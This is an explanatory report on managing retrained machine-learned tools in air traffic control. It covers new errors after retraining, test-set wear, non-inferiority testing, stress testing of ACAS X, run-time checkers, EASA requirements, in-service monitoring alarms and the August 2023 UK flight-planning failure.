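The error rate for turboprops has risen from 0.25% to 1.95%. A split as uneven as 35 to 1 would occur by chance only about once in a billion tests. An airport with many turboprops would be worse off with the retrained version, even though it is better overall.

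The provider could keep the old model for turboprops and use the new one for everything else, which would leave 46 errors. It would have to confirm this on fresh data, because it would have chosen the split after seeing the results. It would also have to maintain two models.

### Versioning the data, code and model

Before comparing two versions of a model, the provider should have a record of each version's training data, data-cleaning code, training settings, random seeds and final weights, along with the libraries and hardware that run it. Luettig and colleagues consider dataset versioning, experiment tracking and a model registry crucial for traceability in certification. The reason, according to EASA's 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, is that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

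Good records let developers repeat the old training run with different seeds. If a repeat on the old data typically produces 45 new errors, most of the 50 in the example probably come from the randomness of training. If it typically produces five, developers should look for a problem in the new data, such as mislabelled turboprop flights.

### A protected test set and a library of incidents

The provider needs a test set that developers never see, and should run every retrained version on it. It should also add each reported problem to a permanent library of tests. If the tool once missed a conflict because a business jet climbed unusually fast, every later version has to find that conflict.

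The library cannot show how often the tool fails, because it contains only cases that went wrong. Developers also know what is in it and may train on it, so a version could learn the recorded case without learning to handle similar ones. Testers can check for this by slightly changing the wind or the aircraft's speed. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) gives another reason to test small changes, describing updates in which the new version fails under small changes to an input that the old version withstood. The provider should therefore repeat its stability tests on both versions and compare the results case by case.

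### How test sets wear out

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use its results to choose or improve a model. Suppose they train 20 candidates that are as good as the old version, each expected to make 100 errors on the 100,000 cases. If the errors are independent, the candidate with the fewest will make about 81 by luck alone. It would look almost as good as the new version in the example, but would make about 100 errors on fresh data.

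The amount of feedback matters as well. If developers receive only "pass" or "fail" after each of *k* tests, there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and the next model they submit could depend on any of them. A bound that covers all these models has to be wider than the bound for a single fixed model. With *N* test cases, *A* possible answers to each test and an accepted risk of 5%, the difference between the test error and the true error is at most

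√{[*k* ln(*A*) + ln(20)] / (2*N*)}.

| Earlier feedback from the same 100,000 cases | Largest difference in error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20 answers of "pass" or "fail" | 0.9 percentage points |
| 20 exact error counts | 3.4 percentage points |

These are worst cases, and real test sets usually become unreliable more slowly. But the table shows why someone other than the developers should hold the test set and tell them as little as possible about the results. However, developers cannot fix a problem with turboprops unless they know about it. One solution is to release the failed cases to the developers and replace them with new ones in the test set.

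Test sets are fairly easy to replace because air traffic produces new data every day. If the provider records 600 suitable pairs a day, it will have a new set of 100,000 pairs after 167 days. Rare and dangerous cases take much longer to replace.

Collision avoidance developers face the same problem with simulated data. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), they generally accept certain sets of encounters as standards for measuring performance, and have used them on several variants of ACAS X. Shared sets make results comparable, but designers may gradually tune their systems to those encounters. Analysts can draw new encounters from the same statistical model, though these will share any unrealistic assumptions in the model. They also need new sets for new kinds of flying, such as hovering by drones.

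### Limits on new errors

A new error that hides a real conflict is more serious than one that reports a false conflict, so the provider should set a separate limit for each kind before it sees the results. The limits below are examples for a test of 100,000 pairs.

| Effect of the new error | Limit | If the version exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never lists a real conflict | 0 | Reject the version, or use the fallback for similar cases |
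| The tool lists a real conflict late, but with enough time to resolve it | 5 | Find the cause and retrain |
| The tool lists a false conflict | 40 | Check whether controllers can handle the extra alerts |
| A prediction changes but the list does not | None | Record the size of the change |

A climb predictor outputs a number, so counting its errors requires a threshold. If an error of more than 200 feet per minute counts as wrong, an error that grows from 199 to 201 after retraining is counted as new even though the change has no practical effect, while one that grows from 20 to 190 is not counted. Running the complete planning tool on recorded traffic shows which changes matter to a controller.

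Even a version that conceals no conflict in 100,000 representative pairs could have a true rate of about 3 in 100,000.

The provider should also compare results by aircraft type, runway, wind and amount of traffic. With 40 groups, about one would look significantly worse by chance even if the versions were equally good, so the provider should investigate a bad result and test again on new data. Developers should not redraw the groups to make the problem disappear.

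### Testing for non-inferiority

The provider may only need to know that the new version is not appreciably worse, even though a *p*-value of 0.07 does not show that it is better. For a non-inferiority test, the provider first chooses a margin, the largest increase in errors it would accept. It then checks whether the confidence interval for the change in errors lies entirely below that margin.

If *b* is the number of new errors, *c* the number of corrected ones and *N* the number of cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate is approximately

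[(*b* − *c*) ± 1.96√(*b* + *c*)] / *N*.

In the example, the interval runs from about 41 fewer errors per 100,000 cases to about 1.5 more, so the new version passes if the margin is 10 more. For pairs with a turboprop, the increase is between about 1,100 and 2,300 errors per 100,000 cases, which is far above the margin, so the version fails in that group. The provider should apply the margin to important groups as well as to the total.

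The overall pass owes something to the new version's better score. A version that was exactly as good as the old one would usually fail, because the uncertainty of about 21 errors in either direction is larger than the margin. If *q* is the share of cases in which exactly one version is wrong and *m* is the margin, an equally good version needs about

*N* = 10.5 *q* / *m*²

cases for a 90% chance of passing. Here that is about 1.26 million pairs, which would take nearly six years to record at 600 a day. A provider can combine data from several sites, accept a wider margin for mild errors, or reduce the number of cases on which the versions disagree.

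The provider should compare each new version with both the version in service and the one the authority first approved, because small increases in risk can add up over repeated updates.

### Searching for cases where the versions disagree

For a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, every new error is a disagreement between the versions. The provider can therefore run both versions on a large amount of recorded traffic and have experts examine only the pairs on which the versions disagree. In the example, the experts would examine 120 pairs instead of 100,000. They should not know which version gave which answer. This method misses the 30 errors that both versions make, so it can compare the versions but not measure how safe either one is.

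Recorded traffic contains few dangerous situations, so the provider should also search for them in simulation. Differential adaptive stress testing applies the search method described earlier to two systems at once. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a search program that controls two copies of a simulator, which differ only in the system they contain. Both copies use the same random seed, so pilots and aircraft behave identically until the two systems give different instructions.

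The program looks for events that make the new system fail while the old one succeeds. Let *F* be a fixed bonus if a simulation ends in a near mid-air collision, and minus the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not. The score is

*F*(new) − *F*(old) + Σ [log *p*(new) + log *p*(old)],

where *p* is the probability of each step in each simulator. A high score therefore requires a near collision with the new system, a wide miss with the old one, and fairly likely events in both. Searching for failures of the new system alone would waste time on encounters in which both systems fail.

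The researchers first used the method to compare a prototype of ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best results from each.

| System tested | Baseline | Near collisions among 27,000 results | Starting situations that led to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

In one case, two aircraft were climbing and descending towards each other at more than 4,200 feet per minute. ACAS X issued instructions for both to level off, but the aircraft passed through each other's altitude before the pilots could respond. ACAS X then strengthened its original instructions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, which issued no instruction, the aircraft missed each other. The researchers noted that ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can make encounters with high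 vertical speeds worse.

The counts favour ACAS X, but they are not failure rates, and many of the results come from the same starting situation. The simulators can also draw different disturbances once the systems give different instructions, so engineers should rerun each case many times to check whether the systems caused the difference in results.

A provider could put the old and new climb predictors into two copies of a traffic simulator and search for conflicts that only the old predictor detects. If several of these involve heavily loaded turboprops on hot days, developers know what data to collect before they retrain again.

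### Running both versions in the operations room

After these tests, the provider can run the new version on live data while controllers continue to use the old one. As with replay, analysts have to account for the controllers' instructions when they judge which version was right.

Shadow running also produces disagreements slowly. At the rates in the example, the versions would disagree on about five pairs a week, so a two-week trial could reveal a broken data feed but would provide little evidence about new errors. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the operational evaluation of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, involved flights across the United States over nine months. A retrained model may not need that long, but its trial should cover the weather and traffic that prompted the retraining.

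Controllers also need preparation when a model is retrained. They learn where a tool tends to be wrong and check it more carefully there. After an update, they may keep checking cases that developers have corrected and trust the tool where it has become worse. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes research by Bansal and colleagues, who pointed out that such changes can make people and AI less productive together. They proposed measuring backward compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

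In the example, backward compatibility is 99,850 out of 99,900, or 99.95%. This figure is so high only because errors are rare. It is more useful for controllers to know that 50 of the new version's 80 errors are ones the old version did not make.

Retraining can change a model's explanations even if its answers stay the same. The old version might explain a slow climb by the aircraft's weight and the new one by the temperature. Controllers who have learned to judge the tool by its explanations may then misread it. The provider should brief them on changes in both errors and explanations, and repeat the oversight test with planted errors that resemble those of the new version.

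### Training methods that cause fewer new errors

Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training, which tries to reduce new errors and total errors together. Their main method, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old one, especially on training examples that the old model got right. In simplified form, the training program minimises

ordinary training error + Σ (1 + 5*r*) × (new output − old output)²,

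where *r* is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty is therefore six times as strong on the cases worth preserving. Yan and colleagues tested several approaches by training the same type of image-recognition network twice.

| Method | New errors | Total errors of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Extra training weight on cases the old model got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
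| Equal penalty on all cases | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Average of 16 networks, for both old and new versions | 1.70% | 25.98% |

Averaging works because the quirks of individual training runs partly cancel out, but it takes 16 times as much computation. That would be too much for many large services, though probably not for a small climb predictor.

Focal distillation helped much less when the new model had to recognise additional categories, cutting new errors only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. A model's margin is the amount by which the correct category's score exceeds the next highest. Adding categories tends to shrink the margins of the old ones, so small changes can turn correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers give the new categories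 an artificial advantage during training, so the model must learn stronger evidence for the old ones, and then remove the advantage. They also train the model to imitate both the old model and a separately trained new one, so that it does not neglect the new categories.

On a large set of images, one variant of the method reduced new errors from 9.15% to 6.09% without increasing total errors. ELODI, an earlier method that trains one network to imitate an average of several, reduced them to 7.61%. Giving extra weight to cases the old model got right reduced them to 7.24%, which was better than focal distillation, although this weighting had done little in the earlier experiment. The best method evidently depends on the task, so a provider has to compare the methods on its own traffic.

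*RAGFlip* (2026) cites research on another option, weight interpolation, in which developers blend the weights of the old and new models. *RAGFlip* itself studies replacing a search component with one that someone else trained independently. A provider that buys a finished model is in a similar position, because it can measure new errors but cannot retrain the model to avoid them.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that set a maximum rate of new errors during training, and others that keep both models and choose between their answers. Its own method keeps the old model and adds only the ability to decline to answer. Such an update cannot produce a new wrong answer, though it may reject some correct ones. In air traffic control, the tool could switch to a conservative prediction whenever the model declines, much as COAST does for flights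 its tests do not cover.

A serious drawback of training methods that keep a new model close to the old one is that they slow the correction of outdated predictions. If an airline now flies its approaches faster, for example, developers should remove the penalty for departing from the old model's predictions for those flights. Where the old model is still right, fewer disagreements between the two models also reduce the amount of testing needed. Cutting disagreements from 120 to 40 per 100,000 would reduce the non-inferiority test from 1.26 million pairs to 420,000.

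### What EASA and the draft standard require

EASA's 2024 concept paper leaves changes to air traffic systems under the ordinary procedures of Regulation 2017/373. These apply to a retrained model even if its code has not changed. EASA's 2026 paper also lists configuration control and change management among the things an authority should examine.

The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, from SAE International and EUROCAE, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained model therefore does not inherit the old version's qualification. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known faults, and the provider could use these to document new errors it has decided to accept.

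Retraining can also move a tool outside the limits of EASA's guidance. Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at levels below SWAL 2 and AL 3. The draft standard allows both levels. If a new version is so convincing that controllers stop checking it, the provider may have to raise the planning tool from SWAL 3 to SWAL 2. The tool would then still qualify under the draft standard but not under EASA's paper.

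### Why the texts exclude learning in operation

Both texts cover only offline learning, in which developers train the model before approval and then freeze it. SAE International and EUROCAE say that preventing online learning limits risk. Given the testing times above, a tool that updated itself every night would go through 167 versions while the provider collected one test set of 100,000 pairs, so controllers would never use the version that the provider had tested.

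If the model kept learning in operation, its own predictions could distort its training data. Suppose the tool predicts a conflict and the controller stops a jet's climb early to avoid it. A model that learned from the unfiltered recording might then underestimate how fast such jets climb. Analysts preparing data for offline training can find the controller's instruction and exclude that climb. If the tool ran at 20 centres, each copy would learn from different traffic, and investigators would need a copy's exact weights at the time of an incident to reproduce its behaviour.

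A model that learns online could adapt within days when airlines change how they fly, while a frozen model stays wrong until developers retrain, test and install a new version. But the online model can adapt just as quickly to bad data from a faulty sensor. Frequent offline retraining is a safer compromise, provided every version passes the same tests before controllers use it.

EASA added reinforcement learning in the proposed 2026 revision of its concept paper. Developers can let a model learn by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it like any other, so the learning does not have to take place in operation. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis by the end of June 2027 of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning models.

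## Monitoring in service and falling back to manual control

A frozen model stays the same after approval, but airlines buy new aircraft, pilots change how they fly, and data feeds develop faults. A provider therefore has to plan its monitoring before the tool enters service. Under EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017), the safety assessment specifies the measurements that will show whether the safety case still holds. These must show that its assumptions remain valid, that critical proxies are still as predicted, and that anything else the change may affect stays within its predicted bounds. Once the system is live, the provider uses the safety criteria to judge its actual performance rather than its design.

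### What to watch

The table applies this to the planning tool that predicts climbs and lists conflicts.

| What to watch | Example | When the provider finds out | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the operational design domain | An aircraft type missing from the training data | Before the tool uses the prediction | Misses errors inside the domain |
| Drift in the inputs | More hot days than in the training data | After days or weeks | The shift may be harmless |
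| Error rate | Climb predictions wrong by more than 200 feet per minute | Minutes after each climb | Controllers' instructions hide some errors |
| Controller overrides | Controllers keep rejecting descents near one airport | The same day | A low number may reflect over-reliance |
| Incidents | Two aircraft lose separation after the list omitted their conflict | After the event | Too rare to reveal a trend |

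In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expects the system to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. Suppose a climb model's domain extends to 40°C, but only 1% of its training flights took off above 35°C. If a hot summer raises that share to 10%, every input is still within range, but many more flights take off at temperatures that were rare in training. Range checks are simple for a table of numbers such as temperatures and weights but much harder for images or speech, for which EASA suggests a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

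Detection is useful only if the system then responds safely. COAST, for example, switches to its conservative model when its coverage functions do not support the learned one.

EASA also expects the applicant to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. It gives no method for calculating them and notes that air traffic management still needs specific guidance, so providers have to design their own alarms.

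### An alarm for aircraft that arrive early

In the spacing example, an airline started flying its A320s 5 knots faster on final approach, and the share of gaps below the 1st-percentile time rose from 1% to about 6%. Such a change can be detected with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when errors come too often.

After each landing, the provider calculates the gap for an aircraft exactly on its marker, as in the tests before approval. This removes the effect of any extra room the controller left. The score after landing *n* is

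*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ),

where *x*ₙ is 35 if the gap was too short and −1 if it was not. These weights come from comparing the two error rates. A short gap is six times as likely at 6% as at 1%, while an acceptable gap is only slightly less likely (94% against 99%), and ln(6) is about 35 times ln(99/94).

At an error rate of 1%, the score falls by an average of 0.64 points per landing until it reaches zero. At 6%, it rises by an average of 1.16. Suppose the provider sets the alarm at 150 points and the airline lands 60 A320s a day. It takes at least five short gaps to reach that score. The table shows the average wait for an alarm when the score starts at zero.

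| True share of short gaps | Landings before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the limit, so the alarm is false) | About 110,000 | 5 years |
| 2% | About 2,800 | 47 days |
| 6% | About 125 | 2 days |

The alarm sounds after seven or eight short gaps if the error rate rises by the amount it was built to detect. If the error rate only doubles, about 56 aircraft will have had short gaps before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and a provider that monitors dozens of airlines and aircraft types would get many of them. Even at an error rate of 6%, the alarm would take about 125 landings to sound, which is 25 days for an airline with five A320 landings a day.

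When the alarm sounds, the provider can switch that airline's A320s to the conservative model at once and investigate afterwards. A false alarm would slightly reduce runway capacity, but waiting for certainty would expose more aircraft to short gaps.

The planning tool is harder to monitor in this way. The provider can compare each predicted climb with the actual one, but analysts have to allow for controllers' instructions when they count missed conflicts, as in replay tests. An alarm based on missed conflicts therefore goes off later.

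### Thales's neural network and certified checker

A run-time checker examines each output before anyone uses it, so it can stop the first wrong output, which monitoring over many flights cannot do. If a learned model predicts that a loaded airliner will climb at 8,000 feet per minute, a checker with a table of each aircraft type's performance limits would reject the value and substitute a conventional prediction.

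Thales is developing a more ambitious version, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Studies AI For Air Traffic Management Applications* (2024). The company already sells a resolver that searches for new routes when two aircraft are in conflict, but it lacks the computing power to examine every option. In the new design, a neural network suggests where the conventional tool should search, such as a promising range of headings. An existing certified module, the medium-term conflict detector, validates the result, and the controller then decides whether to use it.

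Thales trained the network by trial and error on traffic scenarios of 20 to 30 minutes. After 20 million simulated clearances, it solved 99% of the problems and shortened the average route. Andrei Purica, the Thales data scientist who presented the work, said 99% accuracy "is not enough", so the company wants the certified detector to check each suggestion. Controllers who tried the network found it acceptable, though it sometimes performed like a novice. As of November 2024, Thales had not tested the combined system and expected it to enter service around 2030.

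The division of work is sensible because checking a route is much easier than finding a good one. The checker can also stay the same when Thales retrains the network. If the checker rejects a suggestion, the controller is no worse off than without the network, provided there is still time to find another solution.

### Faults that get past the checker

A checker cannot catch an error in data that it shares with the component it checks. Suppose a pilot has accepted a new route but the flight-data system still holds the old one. The network may suggest turning another aircraft onto a heading that looks clear, and the conflict detector will approve it because it also uses the old route.

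Suppose 1% of the network's suggestions are unsafe, and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of those when its data are correct. One suggestion in 100,000 would be unsafe and pass the check. If errors in data shared by the network and the detector cause a tenth of the unsafe suggestions, and the detector approves all of those, about 1 suggestion in 1,000 would be unsafe and pass. Improving the detector's algorithm would barely change this, but comparing the stored route with the aircraft's actual track could help.

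EASA wants applicants who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors.

A conflict detector checks only for conflicts. It could approve a route that keeps aircraft apart but leads into a thunderstorm or overloads the next controller. A provider should therefore list what the detector covers and leave the rest to the controller or another check.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

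The UK's flight-planning failure shows that a backup can fail along with the system it protects. The software, FPRSA-R, had no machine-learned component. It takes flight plans from EUROCONTROL, picks out the part of each route in UK airspace and passes it to the system that supplies flight data to NATS's controllers.

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. EUROCONTROL's system had added extra waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. According to the independent panel's report for the CAA, FPRSA-R found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France (DVL). The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North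 Dakota.

The software therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry. It treated this as a critical error and shut itself down to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against equipment faults but not against a shared software error.

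The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, it received the same plan and stopped again.

NATS's own investigation found that the failure required six specific attributes in one plan. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without receiving one that had this combination. But NATS had specified how the software should handle duplicate waypoints, and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code. Tests in June 2024 showed that even without that logic, another check in the original 2018 version would have sent the plan to staff for manual processing and let the software continue. That check was lost when the supplier rewrote the software in 2021.

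NATS defended the shutdown by arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan, and its case is stronger because the 2018 version could do this. To address NATS's concern, the software could set one plan aside and alert staff, but shut down if several plans failed within a few minutes.

### From 800 flight plans an hour to 60

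Staff immediately started entering flight plans by hand, but they could process only about 60 an hour, while the software processed about 800 an hour at busy times. The controllers' system held four hours of flight data, so the failure did not limit traffic at first.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop |
| 10:43 | NATS tells EUROCONTROL that it needs restrictions |
| 11:00 | EUROCONTROL limits UK airspace to 360 flights an hour |
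| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. It found no reported safety incidents caused by the failure, so the fallback worked as a safety measure even though it handled less than a tenth of the normal number of flight plans.

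The four hours of stored data gave staff less than four hours of usable time, because aircraft change speed, level and route, and the stored plans become less accurate if nobody enters the changes. Staff therefore spent most of their effort updating flights already in the air. NATS told the panel that it would need restrictions after about two hours even with a larger store, because there would be too many changes to enter by hand.

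NATS estimated that enough extra staff to replace 80% of the software's capacity would cost £10.75 million a year. To justify that cost, the extra staff would have to prevent a loss of £75 million to £100 million every seven to nine years. NATS also expected that so much manual entry would lead to more errors. The panel agreed that a full manual replacement was not worthwhile, but asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

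Faster diagnosis would have helped more. The engineer who could fully restart the system was on call at home and arrived more than three hours after the failure. NATS contacted the supplier after four hours, and the supplier estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. NATS has since corrected the software, but a provider also needs a rule for when to call the supplier. Such a rule matters more for a learned component if only the supplier has the training data and diagnostic tools.

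### How quickly a sector can reduce its traffic

The UK had hours to reduce traffic, but a controller who loses a conflict-planning tool may have only minutes. In the earlier example, a controller could handle 18 aircraft with the tool and 12 without it. If 18 aircraft are in the sector at a time and each takes 15 minutes to cross it, 72 enter and 72 leave every hour.

The sector can return to 12 aircraft in several ways:

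| Response to the failure | Time until 12 aircraft remain |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring sectors stop sending aircraft | 5 minutes |
| Neighbouring sectors cut the flow to 48 an hour | 15 minutes |
| Airports cut departures to match, with aircraft 40 minutes away | 55 minutes |

Stopping incoming traffic is fastest, but the neighbours must then hold or reroute six aircraft in five minutes, and they may have lost the same tool. Departure restrictions avoid that problem but don't affect aircraft already in the air. During the 2023 failure, they also applied only to airports in Europe and nearby regions, so long-haul flights from other regions kept coming.

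The temporary backup has to work for at least as long as the reduction takes. For the planning tool, it could be a conventional conflict detector with wider margins. This would give more false alerts, but controllers could accept them for 15 minutes.

The handover also takes time. The system should indicate to controllers what has stopped working and that the backup has taken over, and it should keep the last valid information on the screen with its age. Controllers should not switch back until the tool has caught up with current traffic, since switching back too early could force them to hand over twice.

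### Skills that controllers seldom use

Real failures are too rare to give controllers enough practice. If a tool fails once every two years and a controller works 1,500 hours a year, that controller will be on duty for a failure about once every 12 years.

The provider can fill this gap with simulator sessions in which the tool fails without warning in heavy traffic. It can also have controllers work without the tool at quiet times. Practice at quiet times keeps the basic methods familiar but does not show whether a controller could handle a sudden failure with 18 aircraft, so controllers need both kinds.

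These sessions should also test the assumed capacity of 12 aircraft, which may be based on controllers who spent years working without the tool. If their successors can safely handle only 10, the provider has to lower the fallback limit or increase training. Otherwise, the safety case will rely on a skill that is disappearing as experienced staff retire.

Other staff need practice too. In 2023, the centre at Prestwick had terminals for entering flight data, but its staff had been trained only to make small edits, not to enter complete plans. The CAA's panel recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole aviation sector. A useful rehearsal would include difficult tasks such as calling an engineer on a public holiday, finding the supplier's number and telling airlines how much capacity remains.

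### Recording and reporting

EASA's concept paper calls for recording data for routine monitoring as well as accident investigation. The organisation using the system needs the data to monitor safety in daily operation, and the applicant needs them to detect drift and other departures from expected behaviour. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system runs. For each deviation, the data should show what happened, when it happened and how severe it was, along with the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

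The recordings need to include the model version and whether the learned component or the conservative fallback produced each output. Otherwise, an analyst could blame a new model for the fallback's errors.

These objectives are guidance, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) already requires every provider to react immediately to safety problems, report occurrences and prepare contingency plans. Under EASA's guidance on occurrence reporting, the provider should appoint qualified people with the authority to coordinate the response and start further investigation. If it appoints several, one acts as the main contact so that reports reach the accountable manager through a single channel.

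National authorities must collect and analyse safety information and pass significant findings to EASA. If an authority finds an unsafe condition that needs immediate action, it must issue a safety directive. Under the European Union's consolidated text (2022), the directive identifies the condition and the affected system, and states the required action, the reasons for it and the deadline. The authority must then check that providers comply. If several airports use the same faulty model, a directive can reach all of them before each has its own incident.

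Occurrence reporting works only if someone notices an occurrence. A pilot may report a strong wake encounter, but nobody is likely to report that an airline's gaps have become a few seconds too short. The provider should therefore decide in advance which monitoring alarms its safety staff must investigate and which it will report to the authority. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask how a provider detects and manages declining performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A good answer would include the alarm thresholds, the expected delays and the name of the person who can turn the tool off.

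Authorities also have to decide how much weight to give disruption. The CAA did not audit any of the changes to FPRSA-R, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. That judgement proved correct, but the panel recommended that the CAA consider the capacity left in fallback more when choosing which systems to audit.
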